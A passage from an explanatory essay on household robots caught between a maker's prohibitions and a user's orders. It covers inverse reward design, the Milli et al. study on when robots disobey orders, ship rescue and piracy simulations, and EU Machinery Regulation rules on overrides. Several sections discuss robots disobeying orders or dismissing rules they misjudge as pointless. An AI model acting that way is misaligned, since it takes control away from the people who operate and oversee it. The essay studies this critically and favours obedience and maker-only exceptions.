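where the expectation covers the trajectories that the robot would take in *M̃* if it followed the written weights. A designer is therefore likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour that she really wants in the setting she has in mind. The number β measures how good she is at this. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention. Since *M̃* contains no lava, a reward that penalises lava heavily and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour there, so the written weights don't favour either.

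The same reasoning applies to the child on the bookcase. Suppose the robot starts by treating it as equally likely that its maker wants it to keep away from children always, or to keep away unless they are in danger. The maker wrote "keep away" without an exception. If the children in the test homes all sat quietly, the rule would have led to the same behaviour there with or without the exception, so the two intentions remain equally likely.

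Now suppose one test included a climbing child. Suppose also that helping her is worth 50 points more than keeping away if the maker wants the exception, and 10 points less if it doesn't, with β = 0.1. The maker would have left the exception out with probability 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.7%, if it wanted the exception, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, if it didn't. Because the maker did leave it out, the probability that it wants the exception falls from 50% to about 1%.

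The robot therefore needs to know how the designer tested the rule. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up study, also assumes that the robot knows which other rewards the designer could have written and how it would have behaved under each. Few designers are likely to keep such records for every sentence in a constitution.

### Lava and pots of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The robot that inferred Alice's intention entered lava less often than the literal one. It still avoided lava when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor values for each cell. In another test, one sensor read new cells as the target and the other read them as grass, and the robot chose a target on which both sensors agreed.

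Both robots did worse when software first classified every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the software sometimes classified lava as target, and the other because Alice's intention was harder to infer from terrain that was already classified. A home robot that classifies everything as a child, an adult or furniture before applying its rules could likewise misclassify a person lying under a blanket.

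To stay out of the lava, the robot needs cautious planning as well as inference. It has to choose the trajectory with the best worst-case score across the plausible intentions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the result depends on what the robot compares each option with. In the bookcase example, helping is either 50 points better than keeping away or 10 points worse. If keeping away counts as zero under both intentions, the worst result of helping is −10, so the robot keeps away. If helping counts as zero, the worst result of keeping away is −50, so the robot helps. The robot's beliefs are the same in both cases, so whether it rescues the child depends on which option its maker sets to zero.

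Caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would steer clear of a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expect that asking the designer will be key, but a child on a bookcase may not have time to wait for an answer. The method also needs a starting list of possible intentions that includes something close to the true one. It assumes that designers' errors follow a simple pattern, but designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

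Knowing what the maker wanted doesn't show that the user should accept it. If the maker banned other companies' cleaning fluids to protect its own sales, a robot that inferred this intention might also refuse a fluid the maker forgot to list.

### Disobeying an order for the user's sake

The user's words are evidence too, and she may give an order that doesn't serve her interests. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses when a robot would do better to disobey. In its examples, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but it should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

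In the model, the human gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. Both want the same reward, θᵀφ(*s*, *a*) for action *a* in state *s*, but only the human knows the weights θ. She orders each action with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*/β), where *Q* is the action's value to her, so a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 2, the value used in most of the experiments, she orders the better of two actions 73% of the time if their values differ by 2. The robot estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best under its estimate.

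Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that acts optimally on its estimate of what a human wants never does worse on average than one that follows every order. The two do equally well only if the human always gives the best order. Otherwise, the first robot gains by sometimes disobeying, and as its estimate improves, it ends up following only the orders that are best for her. If she makes more mistakes, the robot can gain more in the long run, but it learns more slowly from her orders.

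These proofs assume that the robot's model of the human is correct. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that the human cared about from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

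Missing features are harmful because they can make a sensible order look like a mistake. Suppose a robot knows only the length and battery use of three routes, and the middle route lies halfway between the other two on both. The user orders the middle route because it is the only one that doesn't pass a sleeping baby. No weighting of length and battery use makes that route better than both of the others, so the robot concludes that she has made a mistake and takes another route. If its model included noise near the baby, the order would make sense.

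A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the orders so far most probable, takes the same actions whatever value of β it assumes, so misjudging how often the human makes mistakes doesn't change what it does. The theoretically best robot may act differently if it assumes the wrong β. A robot using the simpler maximum likelihood estimate also follows the human's first order whenever any robot of this type would.

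Milli and colleagues use that last property to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to obey. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when the model was complete.

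They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their model has only one human, however, so it can't show whether a robot should obey its designer or its user. If the robot models only the user's preferences, and she doesn't mind the risk to the child, erring on the side of obeying her means taking route A.

We can extend the result to prohibitions by treating them as standing orders from the designer. A ban on covering a heating vent looks pointless to a robot whose model doesn't include overheating. The robot is therefore most likely to dismiss a rule when its model omits the danger the rule is meant to prevent.

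### Whether a flexible prohibition is still a prohibition

The usual reply to these proposals is that a robot free to reinterpret its prohibitions isn't bound by them. A prohibition is most useful when the robot's reasoning has gone wrong, and it offers no protection then if the same reasoning can set it aside.

The problem is worse when justified exceptions are rare. Suppose the distance rule does more harm than good in one encounter out of 10,000, and the robot judges 99% of encounters correctly. In 10,000 encounters, it will break the rule about once with good reason and about 100 times by mistake. Letting it make exceptions is worthwhile only if failing to help once is more than 100 times as bad as approaching a child needlessly. Delivering a magazine late isn't that bad, though failing to prevent a fall from a bookcase may be.

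Inverse reward design is harder to manipulate than the reply suggests. The robot infers the designer's intention from the written rule and the test environment, so the user can't change its conclusion by arguing. She can still manipulate it by changing the situation, for example by staging an emergency.

A sensible compromise is to let the robot use its own interpretation to apply a rule more strictly or to ask a question, but not to lift the rule. Only an exception written by the maker, or a person with the authority, could lift it. The drawback is that a robot whose maker forgot about climbing children will stay half a metre from the bookcase if nobody is at home to authorise a rescue. The maker should write exceptions for dangers this serious and foreseeable before selling the robot.

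### A sailor in sight and four pirate attacks

A simulation by Jones and colleagues illustrates why the wording of such an exception matters. An autonomous ship has an urgent order to return to base. When it is 20 nautical miles from port, it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard somewhere 5 to 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back 10 miles and still reach port, not counting the fuel for the search itself.

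Jones and colleagues first had the software weigh the rescue against the order to return. They ran 1,000 simulated scenarios, varying the weights and the fuel safety margin. With a very cautious margin, the ship rescued few sailors regardless of the weights. A moderate setting seemed to work well, since the ship made most of the possible rescues and didn't often fail to get home. But in some runs, the ship detected the sailor and then turned back without him.

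Many people consider rescue a duty once they have seen the person in danger. Jones and colleagues therefore tried a policy that lets the ship give up while searching but never after sighting the sailor. Its overall results were almost the same as those of the tuned trade-off. You could not tell from the totals alone that the tuned trade-off abandons people in sight and the new policy doesn't.

For the home robot, the exception "help a child in danger unless the errand is more urgent" has the same weakness as the tuned trade-off. A better exception would be that once the robot has started to help, it must not leave for any errand.

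In the second simulation, the ship protects a shipping lane, and pirates attack four merchant vessels at once. The ship can reach only one in time. An uninterrupted attack succeeds 95% of the time and takes up to 30 minutes. The ship has the same duty to all four vessels, so ranking duties doesn't help it choose. A home robot would face the same problem if two children were in danger in different rooms.

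Jones and colleagues compared three ways for the ship to choose which attack to respond to, again over 1,000 runs. It could go to the nearest attack, to the vessel with the highest likely ransom, or to the attack where it could expect to prevent the largest loss. Under the third method, a 20% chance of saving a ransom of $4 million is worth $0.8 million, less than a 60% chance of saving $2 million, which is worth $1.2 million. This method prevented the largest losses on average, which is unsurprising because the comparison measured exactly what it maximises.

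A ranking can't distinguish between four instances of one duty if each is simply kept or broken, but a measure of how badly each is violated, such as the expected loss, can. The simulation therefore doesn't show that priorities fail in general. Choosing the measure is hard because, while ransom is a reasonable one for cargo, nobody has a comparable figure for two children.

The measure also needs current facts. In a variation, two of the vessels had water cannons and could defend themselves, and a recent memo from command indicated this. A ship that ignored the memo protected vessels that didn't need protection, and others suffered as a result. Jones and colleagues add that a random social media post shouldn't have the same influence as the memo. They collected no human judgements about any of these scenarios, so their claims about what people expect rest on their argument and on earlier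 research.

### What European law puts above both parties

The law limits what the maker and the user can agree between themselves. Most of Regulation 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It requires the manufacturer to remove a hazard through design if it can, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risk. The manufacturer therefore can't replace a distance sensor with a sentence in the manual about keeping children out of the hallway.

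Several duties bear directly on arbitration:

- **Changing the rules.** Neither the robot nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. This also applies while the robot is learning.
- **Scope of action.** A robot with self-evolving behaviour may not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- **Remote supervision.** The supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position and state. She must be able to see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices must be working.
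- **Explanation.** Where relevant, a robot with self-evolving behaviour has to communicate what it is going to do and why, in a way that operators can understand.

The first duty gives the distance rule legal priority over the user's task and restricts robots that reinterpret their own rules. But it covers only changes that could cause a hazard, so a maker can't rely on it to defend a rule that protects only its sales. The second duty may discourage improvised rescues, because a robot built to fetch things might go beyond its defined task by lifting a child off a bookcase. A maker that wants the robot to perform such rescues should include them in the task from the start.

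The regulation may not apply to the errand. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if the European Union's rules on electrical or radio equipment cover them, so whether it applies depends largely on whether a home robot counts as a household appliance. This exclusion would not cover the same robot in a warehouse.

The requirements for robots with artificial intelligence are still changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that machines will no longer have to meet the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write those requirements into the machinery rules instead. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the amendment still gives 20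 January 2027 as the date the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

Technical standards give more detailed requirements. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots. Following a standard is generally voluntary, but European law presumes that a product meets a requirement if it conforms to an officially recognised standard for that requirement. EUROGIP notes that no such standard yet covers artificial intelligence under the Machinery Regulation.

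### Overrides by authorised people

A manufacturer can keep a rule firm and still let certain people suspend it for a short time. The Machinery Regulation allows this for machines that sometimes have to run with a protective device switched off, and the manufacturer may restrict this special mode to certain categories of operator. The mode has to disable all other modes. Dangerous functions may run only in conditions of reduced risk and while somebody holds down a control, and activity at the machine's sensors must not trigger them. If a machine can't meet all of these conditions, the manufacturer has to provide other protection.

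Suppose that during the errand somebody has locked the door on route B and the user needs her inhaler. A parent could stand in the hallway and hold down a button while the robot passes the child at a quarter of its normal speed. The robot would spend 16 seconds in the zone instead of 4, but the parent could stop it at any moment by letting go. The parent could also carry the inhaler herself, so such overrides are more useful for work that nobody can easily take over, such as lifting a heavy patient while a second person stands close by.

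The person who overrides a rule should be someone who can accept the risk. A competent adult can lift the limit on her own bath water, and the owner can send the robot across the carpet. A parent can decide for the child in the hallway, but a dinner guest can't. The robot therefore has to recognise who is asking, and a voice that sounds like the parent's isn't enough. Anyone in the room should be able to stop the robot, as long as stopping is itself safe, because making it more cautious doesn't require this check.

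The Machinery Regulation also requires machines to be able to log interventions and new versions of safety software, with the log available for five years. For robots with self-evolving behaviour, data on safety-related decisions must remain available for one year. These records serve only to show a national authority that the machine complies, so this duty doesn't give users a right to see why a robot refused an order. A maker could keep a fuller log of which rule was lifted, who lifted it, why and for how long. But that log would also record much of the family's private life, so the maker should let the owner read it and delete it after a fixed period.

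The maker can also use a log of overrides to find out which rules are wrong. If parents in hundreds of homes suspend the distance rule so that the robot can hand a child a cup, the maker probably never meant to forbid that and should add an exception. If one owner suspends the rule every evening to save half a minute, she is using the override to get around the rule, and the maker should limit how often she can use it.
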